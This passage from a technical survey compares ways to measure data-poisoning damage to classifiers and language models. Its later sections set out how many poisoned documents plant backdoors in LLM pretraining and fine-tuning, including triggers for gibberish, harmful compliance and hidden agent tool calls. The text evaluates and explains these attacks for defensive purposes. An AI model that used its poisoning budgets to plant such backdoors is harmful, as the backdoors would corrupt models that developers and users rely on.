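| 1,800 images of dogs and fish | 28.3% | 169 | 8.6% | 83 |

The proven minimum applies only to one particular model. A different model with the same error might take less poison to produce, so the last column isn't a lower bound on the minimum poisoning budget as defined above.

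The choice of target strongly affects how many poisoned points it takes to reach a given error. In the run on the digits that ended at an error of 14.1%, about 3,700 points raised the error to only 2.7%, whereas about 3,300 points raised it to 9.1% in the run that ended at 9.8%. A tester who used only the first run to estimate budgets would conclude that an error of 9% takes about 5,000 points or more.

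The choice of target can also cause a jump. When Suya and colleagues gave the KKT attack the most ambitious of these targets, the SVM's error on the digits was 1.7% with about 4,950 poisoned points and 17.3% with 6,192. The other run had reached 9.1% with far less poison, so the SVM was vulnerable well before the apparent jump, even though this run alone makes it look like learner B.

Sometimes an attack never reaches the required damage. Against logistic regression on the same digits, the KKT attack left the error at about 3% with 3,907 points, while the attack that adds points one by one reached 12.9%. A tester who used only the KKT attack would have found no budget in that range that produced 10% error.

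The damage level also needs to be chosen with care. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* uses the one-by-one attack to measure how much poison it takes to make an SVM misclassify a chosen group of people or data points. At first the attack had to succeed on every member of the group, and a few outliers often determined how many poisoned points it needed. The experimenters then lowered the requirement to half the group. On census data, the attack then needed 1,490 poisoned points for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, though the clean model classified both groups perfectly.

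### Areas and weighted averages

A tester who has measured the whole curve may still want a single number for each learner. The area under the error curve, divided by the width of the range, is the average error:

average error = (1/*E*) × ∫ error(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to *E*

A has the lower average error when poisoned fractions range from 0 to 10%, at 8.0% compared with 9.2% for B. If the range stops at 7%, B has the lower average, at about 4.6% compared with 6.8% for A. They tie when the range ends at about 8.6%. The ranking therefore depends on the upper end of the range, which a tester may have chosen because it was a round number.

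The choice of fractions to measure also affects which one wins. If the tester measures at 0%, 5% and 10% and joins the points with straight lines, B's average over the full range is 6.5% instead of 9.2%, and B wins. With a measurement at every percentage point, B's average is 8.3%, and A wins narrowly. If the tester averages the three measurements without joining them, A and B tie at 8%.

An area gives every fraction in the range equal weight. A designer may think small attacks much more likely than large ones, and can then weight each error by the probability of that fraction:

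expected error = Σ (probability of ε) × (error at ε)

For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that no training points are poisoned, a 20% chance that 5% are, and a 10% chance that 10% are. A's expected error is then 5.6% and B's is 3.8%. If the only possibilities are no poison and 10% poison, B has the lower expected error until the probability of 10% poison reaches 20%.

This calculation is right for a designer who knows the probabilities and considers each additional error equally harmful, but either condition can fail. For example, a 20% error may make a system useless, which is more than ten times as bad as a 2% error. The designer should then average the harm instead of the error.

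The probabilities are the harder part, because an attacker can respond to the designer's choice of learner. An attacker who learns that slightly more than 6% is enough to break B has a strong reason to collect the extra points, while the same effort against A would gain very little. So the designer can't apply one set of probabilities to both learners. Weighted averages are better suited to random labelling mistakes, which don't depend on that choice.

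Averaging over targets creates a similar problem for targeted attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that the average success rate over random targets mixes easy targets with hard ones and hides how well the attack works on the hardest. Among other measures, it proposes a lower bound on the amount of poison each target would need. A tester can calculate this bound from the clean model without running an attack.

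### Relative and equalised loss of accuracy

Other measures try to combine accuracy without poison and accuracy under it. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, compare two of them. Let acc₀ be the accuracy on clean data in percent and accₓ the accuracy at noise level *x*. The relative loss of accuracy (RLA) and their own proposal, the equalised loss of accuracy (ELA), are:

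RLA = (acc₀ − accₓ)/acc₀

ELA = (100 − accₓ)/acc₀

Lower values are better for both RLA and ELA. RLA is the share of the original accuracy that the learner lost. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes of equal size gets an RLA of 0, which counts as perfectly robust, because its accuracy is 50% before and after poisoning. ELA avoids that result by comparing the learner with a perfect one, and gives the random classifier a score of 1.

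Sáez and colleagues tested SVMs and C4.5 decision trees on 32 datasets after randomly changing 10% of the labels. On one dataset, *vowel*, the tree's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9% and the SVM's from 99.3% to 87.1%. Relative loss of accuracy (RLA) favours the tree because it lost a smaller share of its accuracy, but the SVM was still 12 points more accurate on the noisy data, and equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) favours it.

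This corrects a fault of RLA, but so does using plain accuracy at 10% noise, which picks the same winner as ELA in all 32 datasets. The two measures can disagree, though not always helpfully. Suppose one learner has an error of 30% with or without poison, and another goes from 2% to 40%. Their ELA scores are 0.43 and 0.41, and lower is better, so ELA favors the second learner for its accuracy without an attack, even though it makes more mistakes under one. How much weight accuracy without an attack should get depends on how often attacks happen, which the formula doesn't include.

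Neither measure solves the problem of choosing a fraction. At ε = 5%, the ELA scores are 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B. At 10% they are 0.13 and 0.20, so the ranking reverses, as it does for plain error. The average accuracies over the 32 datasets also cross somewhere between 0% and 10% noise. The SVM was more accurate on the original data (82.2% to 81.3%) but less accurate with 10% noise (78.5% to 80.4%). If both accuracies fell linearly, they would cross at about 3.4% noise, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the declines were linear.

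### Fitting a formula to the whole curve

Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, keep more of the curve by fitting an S-shaped function to it. They replace the share of wrong labels with a signal-to-noise ratio,

*Z* = ln[(1 + number of correct labels)/(1 + number of wrong labels)],

which is 0 when half the labels are wrong and about 2.2 when 10% are. They then fit

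accuracy = *m* + (*M* − *m*)/(1 + *b* · exp(−*c*(*Z* − *d*))).

Here *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest accuracy, *c* sets the steepness, and *b* and *d* set the position of the slope. With these numbers, a designer can compare learners by the property that matters for the application. For instance, accuracy climbs from 5% to 95% of the way between *m* and *M* over a range of *Z* about 5.9/*c* wide. Two learners with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in the width of this range.

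The formula assumes that cleaner data make the learner more accurate on average, and Mirylenka and colleagues developed it for mislabelling, not for an optimising attacker. It wouldn't fit a curve with two separate drops. A good fit can also make the tester too confident about the fractions they didn't measure. If they have measured B at 0%, 5% and 10%, steep S-shaped curves that drop anywhere between 5% and 10% fit those points almost equally well.

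### The slope of a backdoor learning curve

All these measures need poisoned models at several fractions, or at least at one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, looked for a way to assess a learner before training it on the poison. They keep the set of poisoned points fixed and gradually increase its weight β in training:

minimise over *w*: loss on clean data + β × (loss on poison) + λ × (penalty on *w*)

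At β = 0 the poisoned points have no effect on training, and at β = 1 they count as normal training data. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on test inputs containing the trigger changes with β, when the attacker's label is counted as correct. The faster the curve falls, the more readily the learner picks up the backdoor.

The slope at β = 0 then serves as the summary. For convex learners such as SVMs, it follows from the clean model by implicit differentiation, as in the early gradient attacks. Cinà and colleagues rescale it:

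θ = −(2/π) · arctan(slope at β = 0)

The learner starts to pick up the backdoor very quickly when θ is near 1 and hardly responds to it when θ is near 0.

Cinà and colleagues calculated θ for up to 50 combinations of settings per learner, with 10% poison, and found some for which the model was accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. They found a similar range of settings when they trained a nonlinear SVM on the poisoned data at each combination. A developer could therefore use θ to rule out most settings with little computation and measure full curves only for the rest.

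But like the influence function, θ cannot be used to predict a later jump in error. Learner A's error curve starts with a slope of 0.8 and learner B's with a slope of zero, so a tester who ranked them by initial slope would choose B regardless of the expected attack.

The measure works much less well for neural networks. The exact calculation is unstable for them, so Cinà and colleagues trained networks with a small weight β = *h* and divided the change in loss by *h*. This gives up the main saving, because each estimate now requires training on the poison. The results for networks that classify photographs, with the attack success rate for comparison, were:

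| Network and passes over the training data | Poison | θ with *h* = 0.01 | θ with *h* = 1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 passes | 5% | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 42% |
| ResNet-18, 50 passes | 5% | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 53% |
| ResNet-50, 50 passes | 5% | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 81% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passes | 15% | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88% |

For ResNet-18 trained for ten passes, θ at *h* = 0.01 is the same with 5% and 15% poison, though the attack succeeds more than twice as often with 15%. The network trained for 50 passes with 5% poison has a higher θ than the one trained for ten passes with 15% poison, but its trigger works far less often. The θ values crowd near 1 partly because the arctangent turns raw slopes of about −140 and −800 into 0.9955 and 0.9992. Removing the arctangent would spread the values out but leave their order unchanged.

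Raising *h* to 1 separates the two ResNet-18 networks trained for ten passes, but still ranks the one trained for 50 passes ahead of both. At *h* = 1, the tester has already trained the fully poisoned network and can measure the attack success rate directly.

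## When test error is the wrong measure of harm

A poisoning attack, such as a backdoor, can succeed completely and leave the test-error curve flat. An attacker who wants one loan application approved needs to change only one prediction. An attack that makes a model misclassify everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the test set raises overall error by at most one percentage point. For such attacks, the tester has to plot something other than overall error.

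### Label flips and backdoors on the same learners

Khan and Abusaqer ran an indiscriminate attack and a backdoor attack under the same conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, presented in March 2026. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The learners were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

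For the label-flip attack, they gave randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they stamped a 3 × 3 white square in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images and relabelled them as class 0 (the digit 0 or a T-shirt). Both attacks altered existing images, so their rates of 5%, 10% and 20% are values of ε. To measure the backdoor's success, they stamped the square on test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

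| Data and learner | Clean error, no poison | Clean error, 20% labels flipped | Clean error, 20% backdoor | Attack success, 5% backdoor | Attack success, 20% backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 10.0% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 16.0% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 17.1% | 22.1% | 18.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
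| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 23.4% | 29.4% | 26.7% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

Label flips clearly raised the error of both linear learners. The backdoor raised clean error by 3.3 points in one case and by no more than 1.2 points in any other. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of each measurement is between half a point and one point, so clean error would rarely reveal the backdoor. Even a linear model could learn the trigger with little increase in clean error, probably because the corner of an MNIST image is almost always black. The model can give the trigger's nine pixels a large weight without changing how it classifies ordinary digits.

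The random forest had the lowest clean error at every poisoning fraction under both attacks. A designer who compared only clean-error curves would choose it, although the backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered images.

Khan and Abusaqer tested no poisoning fractions between 0 and 5%, so their results don't include the part of the curve where attack success rises. They also used a single random seed and didn't report how often the clean models assigned stamped images to class 0. That baseline matters little when attack success is close to 100%, but a tester needs it at small fractions.

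### The shape of an attack-success curve

A curve of attack success usually starts near zero, because a clean model gives the attacker's label to few triggered inputs. It rises as the model learns the trigger and can level off early. *STONE* (2025) plants four backdoors at once in 3D shape classifiers. With 0.3% poison, success reached 90% on some datasets and exceeded 50% in the hardest settings, and raising the poison above 2% added little. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector is a person holding an umbrella overhead, and success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. The rise can also be steep. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), attack success on a language model went from barely detectable at 2.7% poison to over 90% at 4.2%.

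Clean-label backdoors can require much more poison, because the attacker can't relabel the examples. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) plots clean accuracy and attack success for poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% on all three datasets. Attack success was close to 100% by a poisoning rate of 1% or 2% on film reviews, but on hate speech it rose from zero to only 60% over the whole range.

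The horizontal axis also needs checking, because a stated poisoning rate may not be the fraction of all training points that were poisoned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48% and 2% for two clean-label attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, but this is 10% of the target class, so with ten equal classes ε would be 1%. For two other attacks in the paper, 30% and 40% of the training samples remain clean at a stated rate of 50%, so the altered share is 70% and 60%.

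*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why success can rise so much faster than clean error. Suppose each poisoned sample pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label by μ on average and never by more than *B* in either direction. If the pushes are independent and the input starts near the boundary, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far a sum strays from its average) gives, for *k* samples:

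probability that the attack fails ≤ about exp(−*k*μ²/(2*B*²))

With μ equal to a fifth of *B*, this limit is 37% for 50 samples and 2% for 200. In the same analysis, the loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to the poisoned fraction, which would rise from 0.1% to 0.4% in a training set of 50,000. Real samples with the same trigger are unlikely to act independently, and a clean-label sample may have very little effect, so the formula explains a common curve shape but can't predict where a particular curve will level off.

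The tester should plot clean error beside attack success. A model that assigns every input to class 0 has a success rate of 100%, but it is broken, and its user would notice. The two measures can also rank learners differently. In the photograph experiments by Cinà and colleagues, with 5% poison and ten passes over the data, ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images (97.8% against 95.9%), but the backdoor worked on 72% of triggered images for ResNet-50 and 42% for ResNet-18.

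### Groups that are easy to poison

An attacker may want a malware detector to miss one family of programs, or a hiring model to reject one group of applicants. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poison such attacks need against linear SVMs. For each group, they looked for the smallest set of poisoned points that made the model misclassify at least half of it. The size of the set they found is an upper bound on the number of poisoned points an attacker needs.

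They generated 1,430 datasets with two features, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They split each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the negative-class points in each cluster as a group to attack. After they excluded groups that the clean model already got wrong, 12,317 remained. Where the clean model was inaccurate, most groups were easy to poison. In one such dataset, the hardest group shown needed 70 poisoned points added to 2,000 clean ones. In a well-separated dataset, the groups shown needed poisoned points numbering from just over 5% to just under 36% of the clean training set, or an ε of about 5% to 26%.

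Much of this variation came from where a group lay. The SVM's boundary can tilt to misclassify a group at the edge of a cluster without misclassifying many other points. A group in the middle is harder to poison because a boundary that misclassifies it also misclassifies its neighbours, and their training points pull the boundary back. Rose and colleagues measured this resistance by finding a model that misclassifies the group with as little loss as possible on the clean data, then subtracting the clean model's loss. The difference correlated strongly with the amount of poison needed. The group's size, clean accuracy and clean loss did not, so clean error for each group can't be used to identify the vulnerable ones.

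They found the same on Adult, the census dataset, where they attacked 2,736 groups of people earning $50,000 or less. In *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the interactive version of this work, the attack used 1,490 points against people who had never married (ε = 8.7%) and 281 against divorced craft and repair workers (ε = 1.8%). A group was sometimes easier to attack if many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000, since those examples already push the model towards the wrong answer. But groups of similar size that were alike in this respect still differed widely in how easy they were to attack.

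The number of poisoned points needed again depended on the choice of target model. For one group in the artificial data, the attack needed 87 points with a well-chosen target model and 647 with a poor one.

A budget gives only one point on a group's own curve. Rose and colleagues mention plotting the highest error within the group against the poisoning fraction instead, but leave it to future work. *Fragile Giants* (2024) measured the damage to groups in models of different sizes. Small groups were hard to poison because the models didn't extend the poisoned behaviour to the whole group. Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups, while the damage to large groups was similar in all the models, particularly at high poisoning rates. Group size therefore seems to matter more in these models than in linear SVMs, although susceptibility again varied a lot for reasons unrelated to size.

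### Easy and hard targets

An attack on a single input either works or fails in each training run, so testers repeat the run and report a success rate. They usually also average over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues show how much that average can hide differences between targets. They tested gradient matching, an attack that alters training images imperceptibly so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the target with the wrong label. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked 100 pictures of aeroplanes, tried all nine wrong classes for each, and trained eight models per attack.

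The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the 900 attacks worked in all eight runs, and 17.4% worked in fewer than 40% of the runs.

To find the hard targets without attacking anything, Xu and colleagues propose *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). They train a clean model many times and check its prediction for the target after every pass over the data:

EPA = (number of correct predictions)/(training runs × passes per run)

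The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on those with the lowest. The finished model's confidence was no substitute for EPA. In one test, two sets of images both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one set and 91% on the other.

The gap between easy and hard targets changes with the amount of poison. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs:

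| Targets | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.25% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 0.75% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest EPA | 26% | 59% | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Lowest EPA | 66% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

A tester who used only 1% poison would see almost no difference between these targets. In another test on CIFAR-10, with ten easy and ten hard targets, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on the easy targets with 0.1% poison and 73% of the time on the hard ones with 5% poison, so a mean curve would not accurately describe either kind.

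Some targets are so easy that the clean model already gives the attacker's answer, as it did for 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of a target and a wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs when they compared wrong classes. A tester who includes them should expect the success curve to start above zero.

EPA is better at separating the easiest and hardest targets than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for a second attack. It didn't work reliably on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For one wrong class, gradient matching succeeded on 25% of attempts against targets EPA rated easy and 66% against those it rated hard. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

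EPA also doesn't depend on which wrong answer the attacker wants, but the *poisoning distance* does. It is the size of the smallest single training step, computed from the target with the wrong label, that makes a clean model give that wrong answer. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the distance was larger for the wrong class that was hardest to induce than for the easiest, as it should be. The paper's lower bound on the amount of poison needed comes from applying Lu and colleagues' threshold τ to the model this step produces, so the bound holds only for that model.

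Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, which is a sensible way to measure an attack's strength. But the worst case for a learner's security is the easiest target, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick it.

### How many labels it takes to change one prediction

For label flips, a tester can ask how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta et al.) defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes that lets some linear classifier fit all the labels and give the test point the label the attacker wants. In one example, changing the labels of two out of about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough to change a prediction from 0 to 4.

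Their proof that finding this number is NP-complete relies on vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few nodes of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen node. They turn each node and link into a training point, arranged so that the minimum number of label changes equals the minimum number of nodes. For a triangle, both numbers are two. A fast exact method for computing robustness would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

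Their tool instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the number of training labels an attacker must change to give a test point the label the attacker wants. For the lower bound, it splits the training set into small parts, finds the exact minimum number of changes for each part and adds up the results. If three parts need at least one, zero and two changes, the whole set needs at least three. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts the original training points that this classifier gets wrong, because changing the labels of those points is enough for the attack to succeed.

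On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to nearly a third for loan data. The lower bounds were often close to zero. On a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the lower bound averaged 87 labels and the upper bound averaged 2,542, and the lower bound was zero for at least half of the test points.

Gupta and colleagues then changed the labels and retrained. The retrained model gave the attacker's answer for the test point in only 17% of cases on the digits, but in almost all cases on a set of tweets. The attack can fail because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the learner may pick another one. The count can also be too high for a real learner, because it includes training points that no linear classifier could fit even without an attack. On a set of film reviews, the average upper bound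 was 1,758 labels out of 6,920. A rival method that uses knowledge of the learner selected only 67 labels to change on average, and 61% of the predictions changed after retraining. Robustness in this sense describes a dataset and a family of classifiers, so a tester shouldn't read it as a point on one learner's curve.

### Choosing what to plot

The outcome should follow from what the attacker wants:

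| Attacker's goal | Outcome to plot | Plot beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on inputs in general | Clean test error | Error for each class |
| A chosen label on any triggered input | Attack success rate, including its value at ε = 0 | Clean test error |
| Errors in one group | Error within that group | Error on everyone else |
| A chosen answer for one input | Share of training runs in which the attack succeeds | Clean test error |

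A mean over groups or targets is appropriate if the attacker's choice is effectively random, or if the designer cares about the total harm from many separate attackers. If one attacker can choose whom to attack, the tester should plot the result for the most vulnerable group or target at each poisoning fraction. If the attacker has a fixed target that the designer can't predict, plotting the easiest tenth of targets, the median and the hardest tenth is more informative than plotting only the mean or the most vulnerable target.

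The most vulnerable group at 1% poison may not be the most vulnerable at 5%, so a worst-group curve can switch between groups, and the tester should label which group each point shows. The curve is also prone to noise. In a group with 20 test members and a true error of 50%, the measured error has a standard error of 11 points, and the highest of several hundred such measurements will probably be too high. The tester should therefore measure the chosen group's error again on fresh test examples and training runs, as when choosing the best poison.

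## Fraction or number of poisoned points as the training set grows

Most of the curves described so far come from training sets of a hundred to tens of thousands of points, but developers train large language models on billions or trillions of words. We can use a curve from a small training set to predict the damage on a large one only if we know how the damage scales. It might depend on the poisoning fraction ε, in which case the curve stays the same as the training set grows, or on the number of poisoned points *p*, regardless of the amount of clean data.

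Suppose an attack needs at least 100 poisoned points to work on a training set of 10,000, and the set then grows to 1,000,000.

| If the damage depends on | Poison needed among 10,000 points | Poison needed among 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| the fraction | 100 (ε = 1%) | 10,000 (ε = 1%) |
| the number | 100 (ε = 1%) | 100 (ε = 0.01%) |

If the damage depends on the number of poisoned points rather than the fraction ε, making the training set 100 times larger shifts the curve of test error against ε left by a factor of 100. A tester who found no damage at 0.1% on the small set could not then conclude that 0.1% is safe on the large one.

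### A few hundred documents in corpora of different sizes

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a large test of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They poisoned language models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text.

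They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be the best use of a computing budget, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as many tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and used three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

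The attack was a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the generated text and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed a constant fraction of the corpus, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

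In this comparison, the models trained on more data are also larger. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so their greater sensitivity to poison could be cancelling out the dilution. The runs with half and twice the data partly address this, but only over a fourfold range.

Their fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing model further on a smaller dataset (for example, to make it follow instructions), are a better test because the model stays the same. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate at a given number of poisoned examples. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switches the output language needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.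 The required fraction therefore fell from 5–9% to 0.05–0.09% as the dataset grew.

Souly and colleagues say "near-constant" because the fine-tuning results still showed a slight dependence on dataset size. For the language-switching attack they fitted

success rate = (2/*N*)^(0.9^*p*),

where *N* is the total number of examples. Solving for *p* puts *N* inside two logarithms, so a hundredfold larger dataset needs only about 17% more poison for 80% success. As printed, the formula gives 32 and 37 examples for the smallest and largest datasets, which is well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding of the 0.9 may explain this, and the 17% doesn't depend on that number. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

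The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Other models and other behaviours

Some later work generalises the 250-document result beyond what the experiment supports. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents as a key finding that the effect of poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples rather than their rate, without limiting this to backdoors. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether harder ones need more data. They also didn't show that the backdoors survive realistic safety training, and in their own small test, about 100 corrective examples reduced the success of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%. *Compositional Threat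 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that getting gibberish from a 13-billion-parameter model doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

Later work supports that objection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports an experiment with triggers made of *k* separate strings, all of which must be present. The number of samples needed to learn the rule grew with *k*. At *k* = 9, some runs hadn't reached the required accuracy after 10,000 samples, and at *k* = 10 most hadn't.

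In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor makes an AI agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. The experiment varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, although 750 examples made up as much as 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction. This clearly replicates the main claim with a much higher threshold, though the benign data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. With too few benign examples, the model also made the hidden call on inputs without the trigger, so the attacker had to stay within a narrow range of poisoned and benign counts.

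Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, set the fraction of poisoned tokens rather than the number, but their results can be compared by either. They pretrained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, mixed in short texts that favour one company over a rival, and measured how much more often the model preferred that company than a clean model did. The token counts in the table are calculated from the model sizes and poisoning rates.

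| Model size | Training tokens | ε | Poisoned tokens | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned in both cases, the shift is almost four times as large in the larger model. With nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, the shifts are close, even though the fractions differ tenfold. This looks like good support for the number hypothesis, although model size changed along with the data here too.

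Model size alone can affect how well poisoning works. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on corpora of 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so *n*, *p* and ε were the same for all three. They then trained each model to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. With their most effective attack, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after instruction training, when the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies differed in the behaviours they tested and in the later training, so they don't settle whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better.

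Hu and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates with a weaker version of the attack on the largest model. Success by the same measure was 20% at ε = 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, with one run each. They attribute the small rise to noise. The lowest rate still meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish, in a corpus of comparable size. Because all these corpora were equally large, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their fraction.

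*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case that fits neither hypothesis. In its fine-tuning experiment, a model learns to answer in German under a certain condition. With the size of the training set fixed, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction increased, so diluting the poison could strengthen the effect. But when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it. Among 100,000 clean examples, the attack needed at least about 500 poisoned ones, and this minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update.

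Souly and colleagues also found that packing more poison into each batch made the poison less efficient. They suggested that a model may need a certain number of successive updates that include poison. If so, *p* only stands in for the number of such updates, and does so well only while the poison is thinly spread.

### Clean examples that compete with the poison

The number of poisoned points may stay nearly constant because the trigger is too rare to appear in clean data, so adding more clean data doesn't teach the model the right response to it. An attacker who wants to cause errors in general has to change the model's answers to ordinary inputs, and a larger training set contains more clean examples of those.

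In the newsletter example from learning theory, the attacker had to match every correctly labelled copy with a mislabelled one. If one clean email in a million is a copy, the attacker needs one mislabelled copy for a set of a million emails and 100 for a set of 100 million. If the clean data never contain the message, the attacker has nothing to match at any size. By this explanation, a fixed number of poisoned documents should be enough only up to a certain corpus size when the trigger also occurs naturally. If it occurs in one clean document in a million, 250 poisoned documents would outnumber the clean documents containing it only until the corpus reached 250 million documents. Beyond that, the attacker might have to add more as the corpus grew.

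The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a simple bound for an ideal backdoored model, which gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present and otherwise agrees with a clean model:

clean error ≤ original clean error + share of clean inputs that contain the trigger and belong to another class

If that share is 1 in 10,000, the backdoor adds at most 0.01 percentage points. So a backdoor with a rare trigger barely conflicts with the clean data, but the bound doesn't give the number of poisoned examples needed to train such a model.

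The design of the Llama experiment also fits the explanation. The attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues included one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example, and the clean data that grew to 100,000 examples were harmless instructions. The number of examples closest to contradicting the poison therefore grew with the number of poisoned examples, not with the size of the dataset. A direct test of the explanation would hold *p* fixed and add clean examples that pair the trigger with the correct response, which Souly and colleagues didn't do.

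Some results suggest that the explanation is at best incomplete. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text without the trigger, the backdoor slowly weakened, so clean data can interfere with a backdoor without contradicting the poison. The attack by Graf and colleagues had no trigger and concerned well-known companies, which a web corpus presumably discusses, yet its effect still followed the number of poisoned tokens more closely than the fraction.

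### Why general error follows the fraction

For indiscriminate attacks, theoretical results suggest that the fraction of poisoned points matters more than the number. The Kearns–Li limit, η/(1 − η), depends only on η, the share of bad data. Diochnos shows that if an attacker can choose which points to alter, altering a share slightly above half the target error can be enough to make empirical risk minimisation miss the target. For a 10% target, that is just over 500 points in a training set of 10,000 and just over 50,000 in a set of a million.

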